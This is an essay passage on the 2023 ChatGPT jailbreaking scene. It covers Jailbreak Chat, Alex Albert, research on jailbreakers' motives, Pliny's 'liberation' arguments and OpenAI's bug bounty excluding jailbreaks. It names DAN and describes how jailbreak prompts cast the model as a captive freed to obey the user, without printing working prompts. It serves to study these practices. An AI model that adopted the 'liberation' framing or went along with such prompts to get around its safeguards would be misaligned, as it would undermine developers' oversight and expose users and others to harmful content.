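The code-hosting site GitHub hosted a third kind of collection, essentially a folder of text files that anyone can download or copy publicly. The owner can accept additions from other people. The best-known general collection, Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, had 166 prompts when Shen and colleagues examined it, and only two were jailbreaks. Other collections specialised in jailbreaks. SourcePulse's directory of GitHub projects has an entry titled *LLM-Jailbreaks*, which describes a collection of jailbreaks for ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama that had 643 stars in 2026.

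GitHub stars are a poor substitute for Jailbreak Chat's votes. Users star a whole collection, often just to bookmark it, so stars don't show which of its prompts still work. But a GitHub collection is much less likely to disappear than a website run by one person, because other people may have copies if the owner abandons it.

Albert put the code for Jailbreak Chat on GitHub in April 2023 and invited others to contribute, so someone else could have continued the site after he stopped.

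### The end of Jailbreak Chat

Shen and colleagues wrote that Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, while Piet and colleagues wrote that it was maintained until 2024. Both could be right, because Shen and colleagues were dating the prompts, and Albert had added few new ones after the spring. Piet and colleagues had to rely on 188 copies of the site in the Internet Archive, which saves old versions of web pages. The copies run from 26 February to 27 December 2023 and include vote counts, so the site was still online seven months after the last new prompt in the census. Piet and colleagues don't say exactly when in 2024 maintenance stopped, or why.

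The most likely reason the new prompts stopped is that Albert had a new job. His newsletter stopped at the same time, with its last regular issue on 11 May 2023. On 30 June he explained to subscribers, in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer*, that he had graduated, changed his career plans and moved twice in the previous two months, and had now joined Anthropic. He said the newsletter would continue in a different form (he published one more issue, in May 2024) but didn't mention Jailbreak Chat. An Anthropic employee could hardly have kept publishing prompts that worked against Claude. But neither he nor the company seems to have given this as the reason, and the site might have faded anyway once he left university.

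### From jailbreaker to Anthropic employee

Albert's move to Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer hiring someone from the jailbreaking community. Appearing on the podcast seems to have helped. When Albert described the answers he had got from Claude, the host, Nathan Labenz, offered to put him in touch with people at Anthropic. A year later, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Interpreter*, Albert said he had got to know people at several AI companies after the first episode and had joined Anthropic in June 2023.

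He announced the job as "resident prompt engineer", although his official title was "prompt engineer and librarian". A prompt engineer writes and tests instructions that get good results from a model. The work drew on much the same skill as jailbreaking, though Anthropic had not hired him mainly to attack Claude. He helped large business customers with their prompts, worked on training and evaluating models, and took part in the launch of Claude 3. He also tried to jailbreak each new Claude model before its release, and said it was funny that this had "turned into a job in some sense".

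This is only one case, and Albert had more to offer an employer than most people who posted jailbreaks. He had a computer science degree and a newsletter with thousands of readers, and journalists knew who he was. But he had earned most of that reputation by publishing prompts that companies like Anthropic were trying to stop, which evidently didn't count against him.

By May 2024 he was head of developer relations at Anthropic, leading the team that helps outside programmers use Claude. In May 2026, Behind the Craft's *Inside How Anthropic Is Building the Next Claude* introduced him as a research product manager working on the company's next model.

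## Why did people jailbreak ChatGPT?

Albert's jailbreaks helped him get a job, but most people who posted jailbreaks in 2023 had little to gain from it. Jailbreakers usually told researchers and journalists that they did it for fun. That is probably true of those enthusiasts, but it fits ordinary users less well. About half of ordinary users wanted a particular piece of information when they tried to get round a refusal. Judging by logs of what people typed, many also seem to have wanted sexual content, a motive that researchers did not identify from interviews.

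Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, divides the people who benefit from jailbreaks into criminals, security engineers and those who enjoy going against the default settings. Keturakis calls the last group the largest, which is plausible, but gives no count. Studies of jailbreakers have mostly looked at one kind of person at a time, beginning with the enthusiasts.

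### Twenty-eight interviews

Most of what early jailbreakers have said about their motives comes from an interview study by Inie and colleagues. In December 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed 28 people by video call, for just under an hour each on average. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each participant who else they should talk to (snowball sampling). Participants worked at Microsoft, Google and several universities, among other places, and included a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Eight had doctorates, and 24 were men. The researchers approached 12 people who weren't men, but only four agreed to an interview.

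The researchers kept the conversations loose and explained what they were studying only at the end. They also asked people to share their screens and attack a model while thinking aloud. To analyse the recordings they used grounded theory, a method for subjects that nobody has yet described well. Instead of testing a hypothesis, the researcher builds an explanation out of what people say. It took three steps:

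1. They went through the transcripts and attached short labels to anything that seemed relevant, ending up with 265 labels on more than 2,000 passages.
2. They grouped the labels into 16 categories and worked out how the categories were related.
3. They settled on one central activity and arranged its causes, circumstances, strategies and consequences around it.

One study called the central activity LLM (large language model) red teaming, although only four participants had used the term "red teaming" and only two "jailbreaking". Others preferred words like "alchemy" and "spellcasting".

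The theory separates motivations, which drive people, from goals, which they can reach. The motivations of curiosity, fun and concern about harm came from the activity itself, while professional interest and social credit came from outside it. The goals were to play games with the model, make something to share online, and discover risks. Most participants attacked models in their own time, mainly for the sake of it.

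Inie and colleagues used "most" for more than 14 people, "many" or "several" for seven to 13, "some" for four to six, and "few" for two or three. They mostly avoided exact numbers because an interview can't measure how strongly somebody holds a motive. The study is therefore good evidence that a motive existed and of how people described it, but weak evidence of how common it was among jailbreakers in general.

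The sample is also limited because everyone in it volunteered, and snowball sampling tends to bring in people who know and resemble one another. Many were technology professionals. The interviews took place before Jailbreak Chat existed and before DAN became famous, so they describe people who invented jailbreaks or discussed them, and hardly anyone who just copied a prompt from a list. After coding the first three interviews, the researchers invited one interviewee to help with the analysis. This was probably Jonathan Stray, the paper's second author, who is also listed among the participants thanked in the paper. He no doubt understood the subject better than an outsider would have, but his involvement made the analysis a little less independent of the people it describes.

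### Curiosity and play

One participant told Inie and colleagues, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Part of the fun was not knowing what the model would write. Another participant asked for a fight between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the comic-book character Drax. The model instead had them sit in the woods, talk about their feelings and hug, which the participant found much more entertaining. A third would start by wondering whether the model would do something, then lose an hour or two to trial and error.

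Some people made jailbreaking a game with set challenges, such as getting the model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips (a well-known thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal regardless of the harm). One participant gave such challenges to friends and family.

Albert described the same pleasure to Metz. He saw a refusal as a puzzle, and said that getting past one felt like "you just unlocked that next level" in a video game. There was a puzzle only because ChatGPT refused some requests, which helps explain why so many jailbreakers sought answers they had no use for. But Albert also used jailbreaks for tasks ChatGPT would do without them, such as imitating Ernest Hemingway. He thought a jailbroken version came closer to Hemingway's concise style.

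The motives for jailbreaking can be hard to separate. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, used a jailbreak when ChatGPT resisted forecasting the college basketball tournament. It eventually picked Gonzaga University, which didn't win. Riedl wanted an answer and was presumably enjoying himself, but he also studies AI, and the question could have exposed a bias in the model.

Jenna Burrell, the Data & Society researcher, suggested to Metz that jailbreaks can give people a sense of control over a new technology. Interviews by Inie and colleagues offer some support for this. When asked what counted as success, the professionals were looking for ways a model failed, while hobbyists often just wanted it to obey. The paper's title, *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, refers to this.

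### What ordinary users said

People who run into a refusal while doing something else greatly outnumber enthusiasts. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed chatbot users in the United Kingdom in June and July 2024 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Of the 3,270 adults they screened, who closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, about 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. Excluding people who had rushed or failed a check question left 906 regular users, 93% of whom used ChatGPT.

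Grosse and Ebert left the word "jailbreak" out of their questions because people may jailbreak a chatbot without knowing the term. They asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused a request and, if so, whether the person had tried to make it answer anyway. They report answers to the first question from 834 people, 351 of whom had met a refusal. Of those 351, 231 had tried to get past it, about half of them more than once.

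That is a little over a quarter of regular users and about two-thirds of those who had been refused, so trying again was evidently a normal response. But the question covers much more than the prompts on Jailbreak Chat. Someone who reworded a harmless request because the chatbot had misunderstood it would count, even if the second attempt failed.

Grosse and Ebert then asked those who had tried for their reasons, and allowed more than one:

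| Reason | People | Share of all 906 users | Share of the 231 who had tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring capabilities or boundaries | 129 | 14.2% | 56% |
| Fun or entertainment | 121 | 13.4% | 52% |
| Getting information they wanted | 120 | 13.2% | 52% |

Sixty-five people gave two of these reasons and 38 gave all three. Grosse and Ebert report that 191 people gave only one, but that can't be right in a group of 231, and the other totals imply about 126.

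Respondents chose the three reasons almost equally often, but the questionnaire listed no others except "Other". Grosse and Ebert's first draft had only two. The people who tested the questionnaire suggested adding the exploration of boundaries, which then became the most common answer. Protest, reputation and concern for safety were not listed, so the survey didn't measure how common they were. Only two people wrote in a further reason.

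#### Why the survey differs from earlier work

Grosse and Ebert contrast the even split with earlier work that had reported the entertainment side of jailbreaking, for which they cite an interview study by Zhang and colleagues about what people disclose to chatbots. They say their results confirm those of Inie and colleagues, and on curiosity and fun they do. But wanting information was as common as fun in the survey, and it isn't one of the motives in Inie and colleagues' theory.

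Much of the difference probably comes from whom the researchers asked. Inie and colleagues looked for people who attacked models as a pastime, and such people tend to talk about the pastime. They also excluded ordinary uses of a chatbot, such as looking something up. Someone who only wanted an answer and got it on the second try would hardly have counted as a red teamer. Two of their early labels were "motivation; answers" and "goal; getting around block", but neither became a motive or goal of its own in the finished theory.

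The form of the question probably also affected people's answers. They can easily tick "To obtain desired information" on a list, but in an hour's conversation they are more likely to tell a story, such as the one about Tom Bombadil.

#### Who had tried it

In the survey, 168 of 520 men (32%) had tried to get past a refusal, compared with 60 of 380 women (16%). This may be partly because the men were much more likely to use chatbots in their free time out of curiosity or for entertainment. Inie and colleagues, who had a stronger imbalance of the same kind, wondered whether it came from women's lower reported interest in tinkering with technology, but left the question to others. The reasons people gave for jailbreaking didn't differ significantly by gender or age group in the survey.

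People who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots were more likely to have tried jailbreaking. The newest and the longest-standing users were both more likely to have tried it than those in between. Grosse and Ebert could not confirm earlier findings that linked jailbreaking to early adoption. When they put age, gender, experience and several other characteristics into one statistical model, none predicted who jailbroke. They think overlap between the characteristics may have affected this result, since people who are comfortable with technology tend to be comfortable with chatbots too. I still take the gap between men and women seriously, given its size.

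### Wanting a particular answer, often a sexual one

Grosse and Ebert didn't ask survey respondents what information they were after. Two respondents wrote in their own reasons. One had been working on a book with a chatbot's help and wanted a gory scene. Novelists could easily run into refusals when writing violent scenes, since a model may not distinguish well between a story and a threat.

The best source on what people typed is *WildChat* (2024), for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to record the conversations and publish them anonymously. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged about 6% of the users' messages, and 88.5% of the flagged messages were sexual.

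Not all of those messages were jailbreak attempts, but Zhao and colleagues also looked for jailbreak prompts and found many exact copies of ones circulating online. They counted uses of the seven most prominent. Three had names that indicated a sexual purpose, and these accounted for about two-thirds of the 9,845 total uses. DAN had the most users, 531, who used it between four and five times each on average. The most used of the sexual prompts had only 211 users, but they averaged more than 18 uses each. This suggests that many people tried DAN to see what it would do, while a smaller number returned to the sexual prompts repeatedly for the content.

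The figures probably overstate the share of sexual requests among ChatGPT users as a whole. The service required no account, so users didn't risk losing one, and it probably attracted people who preferred not to make such requests under their own names. But the role-play prompts on FlowGPT, which came from a different set of people, also suggest that sexual requests were common.

The interviews and the survey would not easily have picked up people who jailbroke ChatGPT to get pornographic content. Inie and colleagues' interviewees mentioned such content as a risk that somebody might discover in a model, not as something they wanted from it. Survey respondents with this motive could have ticked "Fun or entertainment" or "To obtain desired information" without saying more.

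### Protest

People who objected to ChatGPT's restrictions had at least three different complaints, and only one of them is an objection to restrictions as such.

The most common reason was probably that the chatbot refused harmless requests. One survey respondent wrote that it had misread the question and that "I was doing nothing wrong". There is more evidence about Sora, OpenAI's later video app. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes users who received a violation notice after trying to make an innocent video. Others complained that the rules kept changing and that they had no way to appeal. Many accepted that the app needed moderation but objected to how opaque it was. The study also describes users who treated the restrictions as puzzles, so people could be annoyed by the rules and still enjoy getting around them.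 This evidence shows only that the complaint was widespread among Sora users, not how many people jailbroke ChatGPT because of it.

Political bias is a separate complaint from over-caution, because a biased chatbot answers some people's questions and refuses comparable ones from others, rather than refusing everyone. Somebody who suspects bias has a reason to jailbreak the model and compare its answers with the usual ones. Albert's argument that jailbreaks give a glimpse of the model before OpenAI trained it to behave would appeal to such a person, and Walker, DAN's creator, said he had wanted a neutral version. Still, there is little evidence that suspicions of political bias led many people to write jailbreaks. The participants in Inie and colleagues' study who looked for bias mostly meant stereotypes about groups of people, and the survey did not offer political bias as an option.

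#### Pliny and "liberation"

Pliny the Prompter, the founder of the BASI server, has been the best-known defender of the claim that people have a right to whatever a model can tell them. When Pliny explained their own motives in the interview with VentureBeat, they began with their temperament. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," they said, adding that it made them obsessively persistent. To Pliny, a new jailbreak felt like "liberating the AI" and like a personal victory over a company with far more money and researchers.

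Pliny then gave several reasons of principle, which don't depend on one another:

- **Freedom of information.** Pliny wanted developers to remove the "chains" for the sake of transparency, and pointed to useful or enjoyable things that safeguards block, including humour, songs, and medical and financial analysis.
- **Relations with future AI.** Pliny thought that removing restrictions now would make a conflict between humans and a sentient AI less likely later.
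- **The futility of safeguards.** Pliny called guardrails and content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors" and hoped that jailbreaks would make people realise what models could really do.

The argument from freedom of information is strongest for requests like those VentureBeat listed after Pliny's jailbreak of GPT-4o, such as explicit lyrics or a reading of a user's own X-ray. It is much weaker for instructions for making methamphetamine, which VentureBeat also mentioned jailbreaks had produced. A person could want fewer refusals of the first kind of request and still want the second kind refused, but Pliny's term "chains" covers both kinds of refusal.

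The argument about sentient AI assumes that a model has, or will have, interests of its own that restrictions harm. Even if it does, it's unclear that a jailbreak frees anything. Keturakis read popular jailbreaks as stories and found that many present the model as a captive whom the user releases, but the released character must then obey the user in everything. Keturakis writes that the model "falls from one slavery to another". Keturakis also thinks that the jailbreak writers chose this theme because it was effective. If so, a prompt that talks about freedom isn't good evidence that its writer believed in freeing AI. Pliny's interviews are better evidence of belief, because Pliny was talking to people rather than prompting a model.

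In their notes to the 2025 episode, the hosts of Latent Space put Pliny's view more sharply, saying he sees safeguards as "security theater" that limits what a model can do without making anybody safer. The reasoning is that freely downloadable models follow close behind the leading ones, so restricting one company's model achieves little, and that real safety work has to happen in the physical world. Evidence from criminals' own forums bears on whether this is true.

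Pliny has given up some money for these views. According to the same notes, Pliny and John V turned down work for large companies and refused projects whose data they couldn't publish, and Pliny did not compete for a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic. There was also a dispute about how Anthropic had run its challenge, so principle may not have been the only reason. Even so, Pliny's main motive was probably not money or a job.

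### Reputation

SessionGloomy was curious how DAN 5.0 would do against other people's versions, and could easily find out because each Reddit post showed its score. Twitter showed view and follower counts, and a popular tweet could also bring new subscribers to a newsletter like Albert's.

When Inie and colleagues asked participants about outside rewards, many mentioned social credit for adding something valuable to the discussion, or attention on social media. One, who had done improvisational comedy, saw publishing an exchange and responding to the replies as part of the play. Another said that about 100,000 people had seen a tweet in which ChatGPT rewrote the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*. That tweet probably didn't involve a jailbreak. Audiences rewarded surprising or funny results, which people could also produce without getting past a refusal.

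The first jailbreaks after a model's release got the most attention. Journalists were already writing about the model, and older prompts often became unreliable, which gave newcomers a chance to compete with people who had been jailbreaking for months. VentureBeat began its article on Pliny by noting that the jailbreak of GPT-4o came a few hours after the model was presented. Someone who reported a jailbreak privately and waited for a patch got none of this attention, so people had more reason to publish at once.

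Only one interviewee recalled anyone disapproving of their publishing about jailbreaks. That person wished they hadn't, because it would encourage a "new passion".

Some people jailbroke ChatGPT with potential employers in mind. One participant said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this," and called that a banal answer. Another wanted to keep working on language technology and thought they needed to understand the new models quickly.

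However, reputation can't have been the main motive for most people who shared jailbreaks. Most accounts in the census posted only one, which is a poor way to build a following, and the Discord members who tried to keep the "Anarchy" prompts private were giving up attention. Interview participants were also careful about credit. One, who had collected many examples in a blog post, insisted that other people had come up with most of them.

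### Concern for safety

Many of the 28 participants said they were also worried about what might happen if nobody tested these models in public. One wanted people to stop believing that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had the technology under control, and to see that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately".

The harms participants brought up most often were misinformation, automated hacking, and the ease of hijacking any product that takes instructions in ordinary language. One described a website that wrote illustrated stories for children. It began to show pictures of beheadings after the participant explained its weakness to someone, who then attacked it. Several participants doubted that rude or offensive answers, which had received most of the press coverage, were the most harmful. They thought an insult did little harm if a user had worked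 hard to get it out of a chatbot and nobody else saw it. To them, a forbidden answer mattered mainly because it showed that the safeguards could fail, and so that developers shouldn't yet build certain products on top of the model.

The concern was probably sincere, but it doesn't seem to have guided what most of them did. Apart from the professionals, people generally spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Most had no system for tracking their prompts or results, although many thought they should have one. People don't need such records to play with a model, but a person testing it for safety needs them to tell a developer what failed and to check later whether a patch worked.

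Pliny and Albert both described publishing jailbreaks as a public service. Pliny told VentureBeat that "in a way we're helping do their job for them", meaning the developers, and that companies had been impressed. Both had something to gain from this view, since it presented a hobby that broke the companies' rules as a contribution, though that doesn't make it wrong.

By 2026, writing prompts to test models had become a job. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate collections of these prompts. Some had started from jailbreaks circulating in public, and others wanted to fill technical or regulatory gaps. Their work involves definitions of harm and methods of measurement, which the enthusiasts of 2022 mostly didn't use.

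### People with criminal aims

These self-reports provide little evidence about people who wanted to commit crimes. Inie and colleagues included the absence of malice in their definition of red teaming, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to tell them about anything illegal. Grosse and Ebert's survey was anonymous, but a person who wanted instructions for a fraud and one who wanted a basketball forecast could both tick "To obtain desired information".

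Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, approached the question through discussions on cybercrime forums. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts and found 97,895 threads about AI dating from November 2022 to December 2025. They sorted these by topic with software and read 3,203 closely. One of the three researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

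People on these forums asked for and shared prompts that jailbroke ChatGPT and other mainstream chatbots. Until late 2024, sellers also advertised what Hughes and colleagues call "Dark AI" services, usually chatbots that had supposedly had their safeguards removed for criminal use. Many users asked for free access to these services, but few described doing anything useful with them. People claiming to be the developers of one much-publicised service eventually said that anyone could get equally good or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

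When users of criminal forums mentioned a practical purpose, it was usually fraud, harassment or small amounts of passive income. But much of the talk resembled that on r/ChatGPT. Users posted excitedly that a chatbot would discuss illegal subjects, and the conversations they pasted in were mostly very general. They also discussed the future of AI-driven crime at length. Curiosity and showing off were evidently motives there too. The more skilled programmers often didn't need a jailbreak, because they wanted help with ordinary coding tasks that a chatbot would do anyway.

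Users of these forums had early success with jailbreaks but grew frustrated after late 2024. Working methods became harder to find and usually lasted between a few days and a week. Some users moved to freely downloadable models, which don't change after release, but these were slower and generally much less capable. The safeguards clearly hindered unskilled criminals, which is evidence against Pliny's description of safeguards as theatre, at least for that group.

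The forum evidence also calls for caution. A criminal who has found a method that works may have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers would have advertised real gains and users would have gained status by demonstrating them, so some sign of success should have appeared. That is a reasonable argument for forums, where people rely on their reputations, but it doesn't apply to organised crime groups or governments, which the study leaves out. The researchers also stress that posting on such a forum doesn't make someone a criminal.

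## Why did OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty not pay for jailbreaks?

In spring 2023, jailbreakers who saw their work as a public service had some reason to think OpenAI would soon pay for it. On 16 March the company's president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts on Twitter and wrote, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models." He expected the stakes to rise a lot over time and thought it would be critical for models to withstand heavy attack. He added that OpenAI was considering a bounty programme or a network of red teamers.

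Three weeks later, OpenAI's spokesperson was less encouraging, telling Metz that the company welcomed such testing but could ban persistent offenders. This was consistent with what Brockman had said, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many forbidden prompts would lead to a ban. Developing a jailbreak usually means asking the chatbot the same forbidden question repeatedly with small changes, so a thorough tester looked more like a persistent offender than someone who tried DAN once for fun.

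On 11 April OpenAI opened a bug bounty that excluded jailbreaks. Two days later, in *Report 8* of his newsletter, Albert (2023) recalled Brockman's post and described his disappointment under the heading "OpenAI's jailbreak lip service".

### What the bounty covered

OpenAI (2023) announced rewards from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries". It ran the programme through Bugcrowd, a company that handles bug reports and payments for other businesses. Bugcrowd's site listed a normal range of $200 to $6,500 per flaw.

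Researchers could test ChatGPT's logins and subscriptions, OpenAI's own plugins (add-ons), and any plugins they had created themselves. Plugins by other people were out of scope (Paganini, 2023, *OpenAI launched a bug bounty program*). The programme also covered OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, and the secret keys that give access to the API.

OpenAI had recently had trouble with this sort of flaw. In March it temporarily shut down ChatGPT after users reported a bug that let them see other people's conversations. It admitted that the bug might also have exposed some customers' payment details, including the last four digits of their card numbers. Three days later a hacker called rez0 announced that he had found more than 80 unreleased plugins. Gal Nagli, a regular on Bugcrowd, responded that he would help OpenAI catch such problems if it offered a paid bounty,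 according to SC Media's *OpenAI to pay up to $20,000 for ChatGPT bug bounty program*. OpenAI launched a paid bounty in April.

*OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reported that more than 500 people signed up within about a day, and that Bugcrowd listed 14 rewarded vulnerabilities with an average payout of $1,287.50. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, but a single reward of $6,500 raised the average. If that average covered all 14, OpenAI had spent about $18,000, less than its maximum for one exceptional find. Reviewers accepted or rejected reports within two hours on average.

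### The exclusions, and which of them date from April 2023

The best source for the full rules is a later copy of OpenAI's Bugcrowd page. It includes at least one change made after the launch, but several parts match what journalists quoted in April 2023.

TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quoted the program's central rule, which made anything to do with the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it also had a security impact that OpenAI could verify directly. A prompt that made ChatGPT explain lock-picking would earn nothing, but one that made it reveal another customer's data might have qualified because the leak itself would have been a security flaw.

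In the later copy, OpenAI's list of excluded safety issues begins with jailbreaks, giving "DAN and related prompts" as the example. It also includes getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things and write malicious code. SC Media confirmed that jailbreaks were on the list at launch but didn't quote the example. DAN was very probably named then too, because OpenAI would have had little reason to add it later. It was at its most famous that spring, and people had largely stopped posting it by the end of the year.

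The later copy also excludes hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. OpenAI's examples are a model that pretends to give away secrets and one that pretends to be a computer running code. These were probably on the list because beginners could easily mistake them for a break-in. If someone asks ChatGPT to act as a server, it can write a convincing list of files that don't exist.

OpenAI put the warning "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT." above and below this part of the rules. Pringle noticed the warnings on the first day. OpenAI evidently expected many people to submit jailbreaks anyway.

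### OpenAI's reason

On the same page, OpenAI said that model safety issues did not suit a bug bounty because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that dealing with them often took substantial research and a broader approach. TechTarget quoted the explanation in full when the program launched.

Some security professionals agreed. Melissa Bischoping, a research director at the security company Tanium, said in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) that ChatGPT writing malicious code was a real risk but not usually what people in her field would call a specific bug. She saw it as a problem with the model's training. She also said that companies often limit a bounty's scope so that they can follow up on every report, and may widen it later.

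One way to test OpenAI's reason is to take an ordinary bug and a jailbreak through the steps a bounty requires. For the bug, suppose that a certain link gives control of a ChatGPT account to whoever sent it, as soon as the account's owner clicks on it. OpenAI itself later used a one-click takeover to illustrate its prices, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, and put the reward under its old rates at $6,500. The steps would go roughly like this:

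1. **Reproduce.** The researcher opens two accounts, because the rules forbid experiments on anyone else's, and uses one to take over the other. An OpenAI engineer follows the same instructions and gets the same result.
2. **Judge severity.** Bugcrowd has a standard list that gives each type of flaw a priority. OpenAI starts from the list and can adjust the priority for likelihood and impact. A takeover that takes one click ranks near the top.
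3. **Fix.** An engineer finds the code that accepts the link without checking who sent it, and adds the check.
4. **Confirm.** The researcher tries the link again and it no longer works.
5. **Pay once.** OpenAI credits the first person to report a unique vulnerability that leads to "a code or configuration change". If somebody else reports the same link a week later, the engineer can see that the same missing check caused it.

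Suppose the bounty had existed in December 2022 and covered jailbreaks, and Walker had reported the DAN jailbreak to OpenAI instead of posting it on Reddit.

Reproducing a reported jailbreak would have been a nuisance, because ChatGPT might answer the same prompt on one try and refuse on the next. But OpenAI could have run the prompt 20 times and required a minimum number of successes. It later used a similar test for a different kind of attack.

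Severity would have been harder to judge. It depended on which questions DAN worked for and whether the answers contained anything a search engine wouldn't have found, and the industry had no agreed scale for this. Still, reviewers could have tried DAN with a fixed set of forbidden questions and counted the useful answers, much as Albert did for his website's jailbreak score.

OpenAI's argument is much stronger at the third step. An engineer could have blocked Walker's exact text, but users could have got past the block by changing a few words. OpenAI could also have trained the model to refuse similar prompts, but that takes longer and affects other behaviour. Such training covers many prompts at once, so OpenAI could hardly have traced the change to Walker's report, and Walker would have had trouble showing that he met the condition for credit.

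Confirming the fix would have been difficult for the same reason. A reviewer who tested only Walker's original prompt would have recorded the problem as solved even though reworded versions still worked.

Deciding whom to pay might have been the biggest problem. The numbered versions of DAN were all variations on one idea, so OpenAI would have had to either count each as a separate flaw and pay for the same idea many times, or count them as one and decide whether Walker or Seabout deserved the money.

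OpenAI had a good reason to leave jailbreaks out of a bug bounty, which rewards reports because they lead to fixes. That reason didn't rule out paying for jailbreaks in some other way, since a report can be worth money for what it teaches the developer even if nobody can fix the problem directly. OpenAI had already paid for such findings. As Albert pointed out in March, it hired red teamers to attack its models for months before release, and the problems they found were no more discrete than DAN. But OpenAI chose the red teamers in advance, whereas a bounty is open to everyone.

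### Countless variations

Albert suggested three other reasons why OpenAI might never pay for jailbreaks. He partly accepted each of them:

- OpenAI was already getting the work free. Albert thought this was fair, since he had benefited too.
- It didn't consider jailbreaks a significant concern. He agreed that they were a minor issue for the moment, because the models weren't very capable, but thought they were an early sign of what would happen with much more powerful ones.
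- There were countless jailbreaks and variations, so it couldn't reward them all. He agreed, but said that the same themes and tactics kept recurring, and that OpenAI could reward those.

On the third point, Albert proposed that OpenAI pay the people whose jailbreaks ended up in its test sample for GPT-5. He reasoned that OpenAI must have used a limited sample to arrive at its claim that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content.

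Albert's reasoning isn't quite right. As he quoted it, the figure was about requests for prohibited content, and a company can list those without knowing how many ways there are to disguise them. But the proposal doesn't depend on the figure, and it's a fairly good one. If OpenAI paid only for jailbreaks it chose to use in its own tests, it wouldn't have to prove that a report had led to a particular fix, and it could ignore near-duplicates that taught it nothing new.

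The worry about duplicates was reasonable. The census by Shen and colleagues found 1,405 jailbreaks in 131 clusters. At OpenAI's minimum reward of $200, paying for every jailbreak would have cost $281,000, and paying once per cluster would have cost $26,200. OpenAI could easily have afforded either, but people wrote those prompts with no prospect of payment. If OpenAI had offered $200 for a paragraph of text that needed no technical skill, it would have received far more submissions, and somebody at OpenAI or Bugcrowd would have had to read them all.

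Ordinary bounties have since had the same problem. Clubic reported that curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 because of a growing number of unreliable reports, some of them written with AI. The work of sorting reports was probably a better reason not to offer a public jailbreak bounty in 2023 than the one OpenAI gave.

### A form with no reward

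OpenAI wanted to hear about jailbreaks, but Bugcrowd would not accept reports of them. Under the April 2023 rules, people had to submit these reports through a separate form so that OpenAI's researchers could use them to improve the model.

OpenAI promised people who reported security flaws a prompt first response, a timely fix and credit for the discovery, among other things. It made none of these promises to people who reported jailbreaks through the form. They could expect no money, and had no assurance of a reply or of learning whether their report had been useful.

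The rules therefore gave people little reason to report a jailbreak privately, while a post on Reddit or Twitter could bring them attention. A researcher who reported a security flaw had to keep it confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised its release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. The bounty rules didn't treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, so this condition apparently didn't apply to them and people were free to publish them.

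Payment probably wouldn't have persuaded the best-known jailbreakers to report their jailbreaks privately. Publishing got Albert a newsletter audience and, soon afterwards, a job, so $200 or even $6,500 would have been poor compensation for keeping quiet. The Discord members who hid their "Anarchy" prompts wanted the prompts to keep working, so they wouldn't have sent them to OpenAI at any likely price. Payment might have appealed more to the hundreds of people who posted a single jailbreak, though many of them did it for fun and might not have bothered to fill in a form.

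Some researchers also objected to the bounty's confidentiality requirement. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told TechTarget that it was "shortsighted" and served neither the public nor OpenAI. She said the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements when pay isn't guaranteed, and that the public ought to know about problems a company chooses not to fix. She was talking about security flaws, but her last point applies even more to jailbreaks, because they often go unfixed for a long time.

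### Safe harbour came later

In April 2023, OpenAI promised safe harbour only for research on vulnerabilities. The later copy of the rules also covers research on "model issues", provided the researcher follows the policy. This change may partly answer the objections, since it offers jailbreakers protection, though not payment.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024) that OpenAI extended its promise to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" in response to an early draft of their paper. Jailbreakers therefore probably lacked this protection for most of the bounty's first year.

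The 23 researchers behind the paper reported that this uncertainty led some people in their field to study milder attacks, because they feared the company's reaction to more serious ones. Others shared their results only with a few close contacts. These accounts came from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do such work despite the risk, so they could not show how many others had been put off altogether.

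Longpre and colleagues also distinguished a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, from a technical one, which is a promise not to suspend the researcher's account. Suspension is the more likely penalty, and a serious one for somebody who needs the account for other work. Longpre's group knew of suspensions for public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so it's difficult to judge how serious the cases were. They also said that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly and that Midjourney suspended the most accounts.

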